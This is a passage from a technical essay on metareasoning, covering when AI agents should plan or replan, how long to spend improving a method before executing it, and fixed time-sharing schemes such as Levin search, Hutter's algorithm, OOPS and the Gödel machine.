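Paglieri and colleagues built one of the games, in which an agent had to find a target in a network while seeing only the part around its current position. The other was Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights off creatures, with 22 achievements to unlock. The researchers ran a large model, Llama-3.3-70B, 100 times in each game. They told it never to plan, to plan at every step, or to plan at fixed intervals and follow the latest plan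 in between.

In both games, the model did best when it planned at an intermediate frequency. Its score in Crafter was 0.343 when it never planned, 0.379 when it planned every four steps, and 0.349 when it planned at every step. Planning at every step used about 70 times as many tokens as never planning, but scored almost the same.

In the network game, the agent that planned at every step returned to its position from two moves earlier more often than the other agents did. Paglieri and colleagues think it kept changing its plan. In their account, planning uses tokens and time and also makes an agent less stable, and this instability increases with the number of plans and decreases as the plans get better. Reconsidering takes up a cautious agent's time in Tileworld, but it seems to have made these agents less consistent, though longer inputs and overthinking may also have contributed.

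The best planning frequency varied with the model and the game. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, got sharply worse in Crafter as it planned more. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the network game with at most one plan, usually at the start, perhaps because the game was easy enough for it without planning. Its Crafter scores fell when it always planned, partly because it sometimes confused the plan marker with markers it had learned for its own reasoning, so some of the apparent harm from planning may come from the test's format.

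### Training an agent to choose when to plan

Paglieri and colleagues first tried telling the models to plan only when necessary. The models often planned at every step or not at all, so the researchers trained the smaller model in two stages. They had the large model play 1,024 games of Crafter, planning every 2 to 12 steps, and trained the smaller model to imitate both its plans and its actions. They then trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards it gets, and let it write a new plan or keep the old one at each step. For comparison, they trained other copies without plans or without the imitation stage.

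| Model | Training | When it plans | Score in Crafter | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | None for this game | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Large | None for this game | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Large | None for this game | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| Small | Imitation | Never | 0.286 | 992 |
| Small | Imitation | When it chooses | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| Small | Reinforcement learning | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
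| Small | Reinforcement learning | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| Small | Both | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| Small | Both | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The small model with both kinds of training slightly outscored the large one and used 85% fewer tokens than the large model's best version. Without the imitation stage, letting the small model plan made it perform worse, and many of its plans did not help. As training continued, the successful version planned less often and wrote shorter plans.

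The comparison with the large model gives the small one an advantage, because the small one had trained on Crafter. It also leaves out the computation used for training, which typically occupied eight processors for one or two days. More importantly, Paglieri and colleagues did not train a version that planned at fixed intervals. A trained agent did better with plans (0.387) than without them (0.298), but we can't tell from this how much of the gain comes from choosing when to plan.

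Another language model, GPT-5 mini, judged that the trained agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and replaced another 41% for a good reason, such as meeting a monster. These figures were 16% and 35% after imitation alone. Even after both stages, about two in five plans fell into neither group. The agent never collected a diamond by itself, but it did when people wrote the plans, although one such game took about 20 attempts. This suggests that poor plans held it back at least as much as poor timing.

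The results of training depended on how it penalized planning. In early trials, penalties for excessive planning and other faults often made the agents stop planning. In a later test, a penalty for each token of a plan made the agents plan less without much effect on their scores. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that a well-trained agent may have learned to do much of the planning as part of its ordinary choice of actions. When another test loosened the limit on how far training could change the model, the agent tended to plan once at the start and never again.

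Wang (2025), in *Dynamic Thinker*, came closer to the missing comparison, but he studied how long to search before each move, not when to replace a plan. He took an agent that explores a fixed number of imagined moves before each real one and modified it so that it could learn when to stop exploring. The task was to choose the most valuable set from nine items without overloading a knapsack, and two versions added a bonus for finding the best possible set. Each step of thinking incurred a penalty.

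The agent that chose when to stop scored higher than the best fixed-length version in 18 of 23 combinations of task and search penalty. In the standard task with the lowest penalty, it scored 0.981 with an average of 7.9 search steps, while the best fixed-length version scored 0.962 with 19. But it did worse at the highest penalty in both bonus versions of the task, scoring 1.212 against 1.600 in one and 2.108 against 2.389 in the other. It also did worse in the version with the larger bonus when the penalty was zero or close to zero. Since the agent could have copied any fixed length, these losses suggest that it failed to learn the best rule for when to stop.

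### Calling a planner when a fast policy is uncertain

The agent in *When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) has a fast neural network that picks one action at a time and a slower planner that works out a series of actions. A separate rule decides which of them to use, and it can select a short, medium or long plan.

The fast network consists of four networks, which Labiosa and Hanna trained to imitate the planner on half of the tasks. The four networks' combined output gives an uncertainty score, which tends to be high in unfamiliar situations. The rule uses this score, the distance to the goal and the previous choice, together with a short history of all three. Its inputs exclude the full state of the world, because with that information it might perform poorly in unfamiliar situations, as the fast network does.

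Labiosa and Hanna measured both thinking and acting in units of time. Each action takes one unit, and planning it takes another half. Making and carrying out a ten-step plan therefore takes 15 units, while ten actions chosen by the fast network take 10. Planning saves time only if the fast network would have wandered or got stuck.

They trained the rule by reinforcement learning to reach the goal as quickly as possible in five kinds of task. In Box Push, the agent pushes three boxes onto their targets, and a wrong push can make the task impossible. In DoorKey, it has to fetch a key and unlock a door to reach its goal. In Fetch, it steers a robot arm around obstacles. In the last two, it finds its way through a maze and past objects in an open space. The table shows the average time used in each task. Under the fixed policies, the agent either always used the fast network or always requested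 a plan of the same length.

| Task | Learned rule | Best fixed policy | Fast network only | Share of the rule's choices that went to the fast network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push | 24.3 | 44.7 (medium plans) | 133.0 | 44% |
| DoorKey | 25.1 | 27.2 (medium plans) | 135.2 | 24% |
| Fetch | 12.2 | 30.0 (long plans) | 132.4 | 77% |
| Maze | 19.3 | 24.5 (long plans) | 56.2 | 51% |
| Navigation | 39.6 | 41.2 (short plans) | 140.8 | 20% |

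The rule beat every fixed policy in all five tasks, but by very different amounts. In DoorKey and Navigation, a designer who picked the right plan length would have lost less than a tenth of the time by not using the rule. In Fetch, the best fixed policy took more than twice as long as the rule. The fast network there could handle most of the arm's movements but couldn't finish unfamiliar tasks without help, so a few well-timed plans saved a lot of time.

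Most of this advantage depended on the uncertainty score. When Labiosa and Hanna trained the rule without it, the rule beat the best fixed policy only in Fetch. In Box Push, its average time rose from 24.3 to 73.9. Removing the history raised the Box Push time even more, to 110.7, perhaps because the agent could no longer detect whether it was making progress. The rule did better in Box Push without the distance to the goal.

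When Labiosa and Hanna then made planning take longer, the rule used the planner less. It stopped using the planner when the fast network had trained on every task. Its mix of short, medium and long plans hardly changed as planning took longer, so it seems to have learned when to plan but not how to adjust the length of its plans.

A small amount of random error in the agent's movements instead raised the fast network's share of the choices from about 45% to 70% and reduced the share of long plans from about 20% to 5%. The agent had to finish every plan it started, so an early error could spoil all the later steps. An agent that could stop partway might have kept using long plans. In Kinny and Georgeff's terms, this agent was bold once it had a plan, and it could become more cautious only by choosing a shorter one.

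The planner also had a perfect model of the world, and the world did not change while it planned. In a live setting, its plans would sometimes be wrong or come too late, and the rule would have to account for both.

In a final experiment, Labiosa and Hanna kept training the fast network while the agent worked, adding the actions from each new plan to the network's training data. The rule tended to call the planner where the network was uncertain, so the network got examples of the situations it handled worst. As it improved, its uncertainty fell and the rule called the planner less often. By the end of training, the agent relied entirely on the fast network in all three tasks they tested, Box Push, DoorKey and Maze.

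Here planning had a lasting benefit, because each plan also improved the network that would choose later actions. The best split therefore changed as the agent learned, from frequent planning at first to none at the end. Stopping planning is safe only while the uncertainty score remains reliable. Four networks trained on the same data can agree on the wrong action, and if the world changed without making them disagree, the rule might not start planning again. Labiosa and Hanna leave open whether their rule could track a fast network that was getting worse.

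## How long to improve a method before using it

An agent that has decided to look for a better way of working still has to choose how long to look before it starts work. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, calculated the best answer for several simple cases. They divided the total time an agent takes over a problem into three parts:

t = t<sub>e</sub> + t<sub>m</sub> + t<sub>mm</sub>

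Here t<sub>e</sub> is the time the agent spends solving the problem, t<sub>m</sub> is the time it spends planning how to solve it, and t<sub>mm</sub> is the time it spends working out how to divide its effort between the two. Solving the problem is execution, and planning counts as revision because it produces a better method, although Horvitz and Breese call it metareasoning. They treat t<sub>mm</sub> as a small constant, which stops the regress of metareasoning because the agent only has to put numbers into a formula that someone has already solved.

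### When to stop refining an answer

Their simplest agent can't improve its method at all. It has a usable answer at every moment, the answer gets better as it works, and it has to decide when to stop. One of their examples is a program that refines a medical recommendation while the patient waits. If a perfect answer is worth 1, the value of stopping after t<sub>e</sub> seconds is:

1 − e<sup>−k·t<sub>e</sub></sup> − c(t<sub>e</sub> + t<sub>mm</sub>)

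The constant k measures how quickly the answer improves, and c is the value lost per second of delay. The agent should stop when another second would improve the answer by only c, which for this formula happens at t<sub>e</sub> = ln(k/c)/k.

Horvitz and Breese set k at 0.1 and t<sub>mm</sub> at 0.01 seconds. When c, which measures the loss from delay, is 0.04, the agent should work for 9.16 seconds, and the result is worth 0.23 after subtracting that loss. When c doubles to 0.08, the best working time falls to 2.23 seconds, about a quarter as long, and the value falls to 0.02. If c reaches 0.1, the agent shouldn't start, because even the first moment of work would lose as much as it gained.

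In the second case, the agent would lose everything it stood to gain from the problem if t<sub>mm</sub>, the time it needs to work out when to stop, were more than about 0.27 seconds.

### When planning speeds up the work

Horvitz and Breese then let planning increase the speed at which the answer improves. The agent now chooses both how long to plan and how long to execute. At the best combination, another second of either adds as much value as a second of delay loses.

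In one version of their model, the answer falls short of perfect by 1/(K × t<sub>e</sub>), where K is the agent's speed. Planning raises K steadily from a starting speed k<sub>0</sub>, adding l for each second. The best times then satisfy:

t<sub>e</sub> = t<sub>m</sub> + k<sub>0</sub>/l

The last term, k<sub>0</sub>/l, is the time planning takes to double the agent's starting speed. So the agent should always execute for exactly that much longer than it plans.

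Suppose k<sub>0</sub> and l are both 1 and c is 1/64. The agent should plan for 3 seconds and execute for 4, which gives a net value of 0.83. Without planning, it should execute for 8 seconds, for a net value of 0.75. If each second of delay reduced the net value by eight times as much, the agent should plan for 1 second and execute for 2. Greater urgency shortens both planning and execution, but it shortens planning by a larger proportion.

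Horvitz and Breese use the term "goal-directed computation" for cases where an agent needs a result of a fixed quality as soon as possible. In these cases, the agent should stop planning once another second of planning would save less than a second of execution.

Suppose an agent with the original speed of 0.1 needs an answer worth 90% of a perfect one. Without planning, this takes 23 seconds. If each second of planning adds 0.02 to its speed, it should plan for 5.7 seconds and execute for 10.7, finishing in 16.5 seconds (the small difference is rounding). Planning would not help with a job that took less than 5 seconds to begin with, and 5 seconds is again the doubling time. (Horvitz and Breese also print a ready-made formula for this case, but it agrees with their own rule only when l is 1. The figures here come from the rule.)

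All these calculations assume that the agent finishes planning before it acts. When time is short, it may do better to start on the early steps while still working out the later ones. Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues (2023), in *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution*, point out that starting early gives the agent more time to search but risks a wrong action, which matters most if the agent can't undo it. They found the problem intractable in general but manageable in some special cases. In tests for *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (2024), whenever time was tight, a planner that could act before its plan was complete did better than one that had to finish first.

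### Repeated work and the remaining horizon

The agents in Horvitz and Breese's models plan for one problem at a time, so each plan helps only with its own problem. With a better scheduling rule, the factory would make extra parts for as long as it runs. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how this lasting benefit changes the calculation.

Suppose the factory has T hours left. Its line makes k<sub>0</sub> parts an hour at the start, and each hour the processor spends on improvement stops the line but raises its later output by l parts an hour. If the program improves its method for m hours and then runs the line for the rest, the total output is:

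(k<sub>0</sub> + l·m)(T − m)

One more hour of improvement adds l parts to every remaining hour of production and loses one hour's output at the current rate. The gain equals the loss when m = (T − k<sub>0</sub>/l)/2. If this number is negative, the program should not improve its method. The table uses a starting rate of 10 parts an hour, which rises by 0.5 parts an hour for each hour of improvement, so the doubling time is 20 hours.

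| Hours left | Best time on improvement | Total output | Output with no improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 30 | 5 | 312.5 | 300 |
| 100 | 40 | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 90 | 6,050 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 490 | 130,050 | 10,000 |

With 20 hours left or fewer, improvement is never worthwhile. As the horizon gets longer, the best share of time to spend on improvement rises towards a half but never reaches it. The production time is always the improvement time plus the doubling time, as in Horvitz and Breese's model. The model is no longer believable in the last row, since few factories could become 25 times as fast through better scheduling.

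The same answer follows from a general rule for when to stop waiting and collect a reward. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, argue that an agent should wait as long as the reward grows faster than the agent discounts it. In the 100-hour case, the reward is the line's hourly output, and the shrinking time left to use the line plays the role of discounting. After 40 hours of improvement, another hour would raise the line's output by a sixtieth and use up a sixtieth of the remaining time.

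An agent that overestimates its horizon can achieve less than one that never improves its method. If the program plans for 100 hours and the factory closes after 50, it will have made only 300 parts, while the old method would have made 500.

Economists have long applied the same reasoning to people. *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings* (Ben-Porath, 1967) models someone who divides each year between earning and learning. A skill is worth less to an older worker, who has fewer years left to use it, so people do most of their learning when young. In this model, learning stops being worthwhile exactly at retirement.

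*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) tested whether reusing automatically generated skills made programming agents cheaper to run. In one set-up, the skills cut the cost of 300 tasks by 22.3%, but the saving shrank to 2.7% after including the $37.59 spent producing them. If the agents had used the same skills for 3,000 tasks, producing them would have cost less than 2% as much as running the tasks without skills.

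An agent often doesn't know how much work lies ahead. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) considers a developer who can train a language model for longer so that it uses less computation per run. The break-even point, in output tokens, is the extra training computation divided by the computation saved per token. If demand is uncertain but the computation per token is fixed, the developer can calculate the average net saving from the average forecast of demand. But the chance of any net saving depends on how likely each level of demand is. A small chance of enormous demand can make the training worthwhile on average even if it will probably use more computation than it saves.

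### Why improvement comes first

In the factory model, all the improvement should come before any production. Suppose a schedule has an hour of production just before an hour of improvement. If the program swaps them, the total improvement stays the same, but the production hour now runs at the faster rate and yields half a part more. Every such swap increases output, so the program should keep swapping until all the improvement comes first.

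Spreading the improvement work out can greatly reduce output. If the program spent the same share of each of the 100 hours on improvement, the best share would be 30%, and the factory would make 1,225 parts instead of 1,800, because much of the improvement would come too late to be very useful.

The swapping argument assumes that an hour of improvement is equally productive whenever it happens, that its results are predictable and last until the end, and that a part made today is worth the same as a part made tomorrow.

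### Diminishing returns

Improvement usually gets harder as the agent uses up the easy gains. Suppose the first 20 hours of improvement each add 0.5 parts an hour, as before, but later hours add only 0.1. The program should now stop improving after 20 hours, and the factory makes 1,600 parts. Improvement should still come first, because moving it earlier still increases output.

The result is different if the returns diminish within each day and recover by the next. For example, the program might need a night's production records to test each batch of changes, so that only two hours of improvement in every ten-hour day are useful. Over ten days, it should then spend two hours a day on improvement for the first seven days and none for the last three. Ben-Porath (1970), in *The Production of Human Capital over Time*, argues that people spread their learning over many years for this reason.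 The more someone tries to learn in a single period, the more they have to give up for each additional skill. Even so, people in his model learn steadily less as they age.

An agent may also have reason to spread its improvement over time if each extra unit of output is worth less than the last. Tannira and Bettencourt show this for an animal that can use its energy to grow or to reproduce. If its number of offspring rises in proportion to the energy it puts into them, it should put all its energy into growth until it reaches a certain size, then all of it into reproduction. If each additional unit of energy adds fewer offspring than the last, it should do both at once. The same would apply to a factory whose customers wanted a steady supply and paid little for a sudden surplus. A maximiser that counts parts has no such reason, because every part is worth the same to it.

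Even that maximiser may be unable to stop production completely. If the factory has to sell enough parts each day to pay for its electricity, the maximiser can spend only the remaining processing time on improvement. Tannira and Bettencourt find something similar for people close to subsistence, who appear very impatient because they can barely save, even if they care about the future as much as anyone else.

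### Unknown returns

So far we have assumed that the program knows how much each hour of improvement will achieve. Suppose instead that there is an equal chance that every hour of improvement adds 0.5 parts an hour or that none adds anything. If the program had to fix the improvement time in advance, it should choose 30 hours, for an average output of 1,225 parts. If it could find out after 5 hours whether improvement was working, it would either continue to 40 hours or stop improving immediately, and the average would rise to 1,375. In this example, the program should still improve itself first, but in stages, checking its progress.

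Breese and Horvitz (2013) tested a rule of this kind in *Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks*. A belief network is a diagram of how uncertain facts depend on one another, and a computer can often draw conclusions from it faster after reorganising it. Their program searched for a good reorganisation and decided every half second whether to keep searching, based on what it had found so far and on records from many other networks. They compared this program with one that accepted the first reorganisation it found.

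On random networks of 30 facts, the program that checked its progress often did better, but its advantage depended on how quickly an answer lost value with delay. The two programs did equally well under a range of deadlines. When answers lost value slowly, the one that checked its progress did very slightly worse. The first reorganisation was usually so good that there was little left to improve. When answers lost value very quickly, though, even an unlikely improvement could be valuable enough to justify searching for it.

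An estimate of what it costs to improve a method should also include failed attempts. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), an expensive AI model wrote reusable skills for robots, which could then carry out the tasks at almost no further cost. Only seven attempts produced a finished skill, at a median cost of $6.69. Another 12 failed, and each of those cost between about $11 and $120. With the failures included, the average cost per finished skill was $55, about eight times the median cost of a successful attempt.

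An uncertain agent has reason to spread its revisions out when it can learn what it needs to know only by working. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, studied a company choosing between two website designs. It could show both equally often until it had enough evidence and then commit to one, or it could keep adjusting its choice all month. They measured *regret*, the reward lost compared with using the better design from the start. In the long run, the best method that committed to one design had twice the regret of the best method that never did. A company that commits can't respond if later results are disappointing.

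Their result concerns real trials, not computation, so it doesn't apply to a program that can test every rule in a reliable simulation. It applies, at least roughly, if a rule's faults show up only when the factory runs the line. In that case, the program should make some improvements early and keep some capacity for later changes.

### Improvements that speed up later improvement

A better method of improvement makes every later hour of improving more productive, which strengthens the case for improving first. Suppose each hour of improvement raises the line's output by 5% of its current rate, instead of by a fixed 0.5 parts. The first hour has almost the same effect as before, but the gains now compound. With 100 hours left, the program should spend 80 hours improving and 20 producing, which makes about 10,900 parts. With 200 hours left, it should spend 180 improving and still only 20 producing.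 The share of time spent improving is no longer limited to half, and with no fixed end, the program could by the same reasoning postpone production forever.

Ben-Porath's 1967 model has a similar phase, in which young people may do nothing but learn, partly because what they learn makes later learning easier.

Real gains of this kind seem to be more modest. *Skill∞* (2026) had an AI agent improve the instructions it used for writing task skills. This took about as many tokens as writing and refining eleven skills. Averaged over the 83 skills the agent went on to produce, it added less than 15% to the tokens used for each. An agent that needed only a dozen skills would have nearly doubled its token use.

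*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models these feedback loops for AI development as a whole. The result depends on the product of the *elasticities* around each loop, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. If a 10% gain leads to a further gain of 5%, and that leads to one of 2.5%, the gains soon fade. The paper's rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. If gains fade like this, an agent should still improve its method first, but for much less time than under the compounding model.

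### When an improvement may not last

The factory might close without warning while the program is still improving its method. Suppose there is a 2% chance of this every hour and no other limit on how long the factory can run. The program would maximise its average output by improving its method for about 30 hours and then producing parts until the factory closes. There would be a 45% chance that the factory closed before making any parts.

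An agent that maximises only its average output would accept the risk of a sudden end. Koshkin, Zalles and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal allocation in annual plants with density dependent fitness*, found the same pattern in a model of plants that may die before they set seed. If the payoff rises in proportion to the amount of seed or faster, the best schedule switches at most once, from growing to reproducing. If the payoff rises more slowly, the best schedule can include a period of doing both, which lets the plant set some seed in case it dies early. So the risk of a sudden end favours spreading improvement out only if the agent cares more about avoiding a very low output than about achieving a very high one.

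Even a simple maximiser has a reason to go back to revising its methods when the world changes. In Ben-Porath's 1967 model, the gradual deterioration of a skill affects investment exactly as a higher interest rate does. If an improvement to the factory lost 2% of its value every hour, its total benefit would never exceed 50 hours' worth at the initial rate, however long the factory ran.

Changes can also wipe out improvements all at once. Suppose the factory has 1,000 hours left, but a new mix of orders arrives every 50 hours and returns the line to 10 parts an hour. The 490 hours of improvement in the table would be almost entirely wasted. The program should instead plan each 50-hour period separately, improving for the first 15 hours and producing for the other 35. Over the 1,000 hours it would make 12,250 parts, compared with 10,000 if it never improved. The program would then keep improving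 its method throughout the factory's life, but still at the start of each period. If the orders changed every 20 hours, it should not improve its method at all, however long the factory had left.

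## Fixed shares of time and the Gödel machine

To calculate how long to spend improving its method, an agent needs to know how much each hour of improvement will add and how long it can use the result. An agent that knows neither can still limit the time it loses by giving improvement a fixed share of its processing time. If the share is a tenth, a job that would have taken nine hours takes at most ten, even if the agent never finds an improvement.

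A fixed share gives up part of the possible gain from searching for better rules, but it keeps the loss small and known if there is nothing to find. Suppose the factory has 1,000 hours left, and its line would make 100 parts an hour with the whole processor on execution. With a tenth of the processor searching, the line makes 90 an hour, so a failed search leaves the factory with 90,000 parts instead of 100,000. Now suppose 10 hours of processing would turn up a rule that raises output by half. At a tenth of the processor, the program finds the rule after 100 hours and keeps searching, and the factory makes 130,500 parts in all. It would have made 148,500 if the program had stopped the line to search for the first 10 hours and then given the whole processor to execution, but choosing that schedule would have required knowing in advance what the search would find.

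Giving revision a share s of the processor's time slows execution by a factor of 1/(1 − s) and the search by 1/s. A share of 1% hardly slows execution, but the search takes a hundred times as long as it would with the whole processor. With an even split, both take twice as long. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber (2004) suggests an even split for designers who can't decide between two ways of searching for a plan. One of the two may need so much memory that it runs 10,000 times slower, but running both side by side takes at most about twice as long as running the faster one alone.

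These limits apply to time, and an agent that runs a tenth slower can lose much more than a tenth of its output. If the factory's machines jam whenever a command arrives late, spending even a small share of time on revision could stop the production line.

### Levin search

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed giving every possible program a fixed share of the time. His method, called Levin search or universal search, is for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. It runs all programs side by side and stops when one produces an answer that passes the check. A program l bits long gets a share of 2<sup>−l</sup>, so each extra bit halves the share, and a 10-bit program gets about a thousandth of the time. The shares total at most 1 as long as no program's code is the beginning of another's.

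No computer can run infinitely many programs at once, so the search runs in phases. Phase i runs every program of up to i bits, each for 2<sup>i−l</sup> steps, where l is the program's length in bits. In phase 12, for example, a 10-bit program gets 4 steps and a 12-bit program gets 1. If no program succeeds, phase 13 doubles the steps for each program and adds the 13-bit programs.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the limit on how long the search takes. If some program p of length l(p) solves the problem, then:

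total time ≤ 2<sup>l(p)</sup> × (time p takes, including the time to check its answer)

The factor 2<sup>l(p)</sup> stays the same however large the problem is, so Levin search is as fast as the best program for the job, up to a constant, even if no one knows which program that is. But the constant can be very large. For a 50-bit program, an example from Schaul and Schmidhuber's *Towards Practical Universal Search*, it is about 10<sup>15</sup>. If that program needed one second by itself, the search could take 36 million years.

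Levin search doesn't separate execution from revision, because running a program is both an attempt at the task and a test of a strategy. This works only if wrong answers are harmless and quick to detect. The factory can't quickly check a scheduling rule, because the rule's value depends on how many parts the line makes in all the time it has left.

Schaul and Schmidhuber made the method practical by sharing time among a few good programs instead of all possible ones. Their test problems asked whether any combination of 250 true-or-false values satisfies a list of conditions. One existing program was fast when such a combination existed but never stopped when there was none. Another could handle both cases but was much slower. Schaul and Schmidhuber gave a third of the time to the slower program, a third to one run of the faster program, and a third to more runs of the faster program from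 other random starting points. This schedule can never take more than about three times as long as the better of the two programs. On 100 problems, half of them without a solution, it did about as well as an ideal solver that always used the best program and starting point, apart from a constant slowdown.

### Hutter's algorithm

Levin search has to check every answer it gets. Hutter's algorithm instead looks for proofs that a program always gives the right answer. It starts from an exact specification of the problem, such as a slow program that solves it, and runs three processes at once:

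- *Proof search* gets 10% of the time. It goes through all possible proofs, shortest first, and picks out those showing that some program p solves the problem for every input x within a time limit t<sub>p</sub>(x).
- *Time-limit calculation* gets another 10%. It works out these limits for the input at hand, to find out which of the proven programs will finish soonest.
- *Running* gets 80%. It runs the program with the lowest limit so far for 1 step, then 2, then 4 and so on, and each time starts afresh with whichever program is then the best.

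Execution therefore gets 80% of the time and revision gets 20%. Hutter proved that, for every program p with such a proof, the algorithm's total time on input x is at most:

5·t<sub>p</sub>(x) + d<sub>p</sub>·b<sub>p</sub>(x) + c<sub>p</sub>

Here b<sub>p</sub>(x) is the time it takes to calculate the limit t<sub>p</sub>(x), and d<sub>p</sub> and c<sub>p</sub> are constants that depend on p but not on x. One of Hutter's examples is multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers. The standard method takes about 2n<sup>3</sup> steps, and a faster known method takes a constant times n<sup>2.81</sup>. There might be an undiscovered method that takes a constant times n<sup>2</sup> log n. If there is, and if someone could in principle prove that it works within that limit, Hutter's algorithm comes within a factor of about 5 of the limit on large enough tables, even if nobody has discovered the method.

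The split accounts for only a small part of the factor of 5. Giving 80% of the time to running the program slows it by a factor of 1.25 (1/0.8). The remaining factor of 4 comes from restarting the program. The last run may get up to twice as many steps as the program needs, and all the earlier runs together take about as long.

A designer can lower the factor towards 4 by giving a larger share of the time to running, but this raises the two constants. With 98% for running and 1% for each of the other processes, the factor falls to about 4.08 and both constants become ten times as large. Hutter wrote that he could not get below 4. Schmidhuber later reported, citing a personal communication with Hutter, that the factor can be made as close to 1 as desired.

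The additive constant c<sub>p</sub> is the real difficulty. For a proof that is l bits long, Hutter's formula is:

c<sub>p</sub> = 40 · 2<sup>l+1</sup> · O(l<sup>2</sup>)

The last term grows with the square of the proof's length. For a 100-bit proof, the rest of the formula already comes to more than 10<sup>32</sup> steps, which would take a computer running a billion billion steps a second about three million years. A hundred bits is only about a dozen typed characters, and each additional bit doubles the number of steps.

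If the algorithm solves the same problem for many inputs, it can keep the proofs it has found, so most of this delay occurs only once. Even so, no real agent has enough work to justify a delay this long. Hutter suggests that better theorem provers could shorten the delay.

Some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is a much faster one. Hutter avoids this difficulty by comparing his algorithm only with programs that have a proof. His result doesn't apply to poorly specified problems, such as "make as many sound parts as possible in a changing market", which doesn't exactly specify the right answer.

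Hutter mentions another limit, which Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to him. Hutter's argument that the algorithm always gives the right answer can't be turned into a proof within the proof system that the algorithm searches. Such a proof would show that the system is *consistent*, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

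### OOPS

Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, reuses solutions to earlier problems instead of starting each search from nothing. It works through a series of tasks and stores each successful program where later programs can read it but not change it. When a new task arrives, OOPS gives half its search time to programs that extend the latest successful program. It tests these only on the new task, because they already solve the earlier ones. The other half goes to fresh programs, which may copy or call stored code. If the goal is one program for the whole series, OOPS tests the fresh programs on all the tasks so far.

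Because OOPS splits its time evenly between extending the old solution and testing fresh programs, the search takes at most twice as long as it would if all the time went to whichever approach works. Schmidhuber calculates that OOPS is about 8 times slower than a theoretical ideal that gives each program exactly the share of time its initial probability justifies.

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on 60 tasks. In the first 30, it had to write a row of 1s followed by an equal number of 2s, with the number of 1s ranging from 1 to 30. It found a general solution in about a third of a day on a personal computer. The other 30 tasks were versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. Within a few more days, OOPS found a program that solves every version up to 30 disks, the largest of which takes over a billion moves. It had reused part of its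 earlier solution to change the probabilities it gave to different programs, which made the search about 1,000 times faster. Schmidhuber had chosen the first set of tasks to teach OOPS about recursion, in which a program calls itself, so the result shows how much a well-chosen series of tasks can help.

Because its split is fixed, OOPS may keep using up to three quarters of its time to look for a faster program even after it has found the best possible one for all its tasks. Like Levin search, it needs a quick way to check each answer.

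### How the Gödel machine works

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent that can rewrite any part of its own program, including the part that divides its time. At the start, a fixed fraction of the time goes to an initial policy, which chooses the agent's actions and can be any existing problem-solving program. The rest goes to a proof searcher, which handles revisions to the program. Schmidhuber leaves the fraction to the designer.

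The designer also gives the machine a set of axioms, the statements from which its proofs start. They describe:

- how the hardware changes from one step to the next;
- which inputs count as rewards, and what each computation and action costs;
- what the designer knows about the environment, which may be only a range of possibilities;
- the rules of arithmetic, logic and probability;
- the machine's own initial program;
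- the utility function, which defines the goal.

A program can contain a complete description of itself without going round in circles, just as a program can print its own code.

The proof searcher runs small programs that write proofs, and it can share time among them as Levin search does. These programs can add a line to a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, or recording what they have just read from the machine's memory, so they can't write an invalid proof. They can also produce a candidate rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*. It may slightly change one routine or replace the whole program, including the proof searcher.

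The machine runs the rewrite only if it finds a proof of the *target theorem*:

u(switch to the rewrite at time t<sub>1</sub>) > u(keep running the present program at time t<sub>1</sub>)

The utility u is usually the total reward the machine can expect from that moment until the end of its life at time T:

u = E[r(t<sub>1</sub>) + r(t<sub>1</sub> + 1) + … + r(T)]

The time t<sub>1</sub> lies slightly in the future because checking a proof and making the switch take time. If t<sub>1</sub> has already passed when the machine completes the proof, the proof no longer counts and the search continues.

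A proof can replace a trial that would take too long. An AI can directly measure how much reward a strategy earns over a lifetime only by following it for a lifetime, which leaves no time to use the result. Checking a proof about the strategy is usually quick, though finding one may not be.

### Why a proven switch is the best available

By Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, if the axioms are consistent, then whenever the machine switches, switching at that moment has a higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce a different rewrite later. The machine therefore doesn't miss a better improvement by taking the first one it finds.

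In Schmidhuber's argument, the machine can either run the rewrite it has found or keep running its present program. The present program includes the proof searcher, so the value of keeping that program already includes every better rewrite the searcher might find later, weighted by how likely and how late it is. A proof that switching now is better therefore also proves that none of those later rewrites is worth waiting for.

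Suppose the factory has 50 hours left and makes 100 parts an hour. The proof searcher has found a rule that would raise output to 110 parts an hour. Installing any new rule stops the line for an hour, though the search continues. Switching would yield 5,390 parts, compared with 5,000 under the old rule. But suppose that, whichever rule the factory uses in the meantime, the search will later find one that raises output to 120 parts an hour.

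| When the search finds the 120-part rule | Install the 110-part rule now, then the 120-part rule | Keep the old rule until the 120-part rule arrives |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 hours | 5,670 parts | 5,680 parts |
| After 20 hours | 5,570 parts | 5,480 parts |

If the better rule is 10 hours away, the target theorem for immediately installing the 110-part rule is false, and the machine should keep its old rule. If the better rule is 20 hours away, the theorem is true, and the machine should switch as soon as it can prove the theorem.

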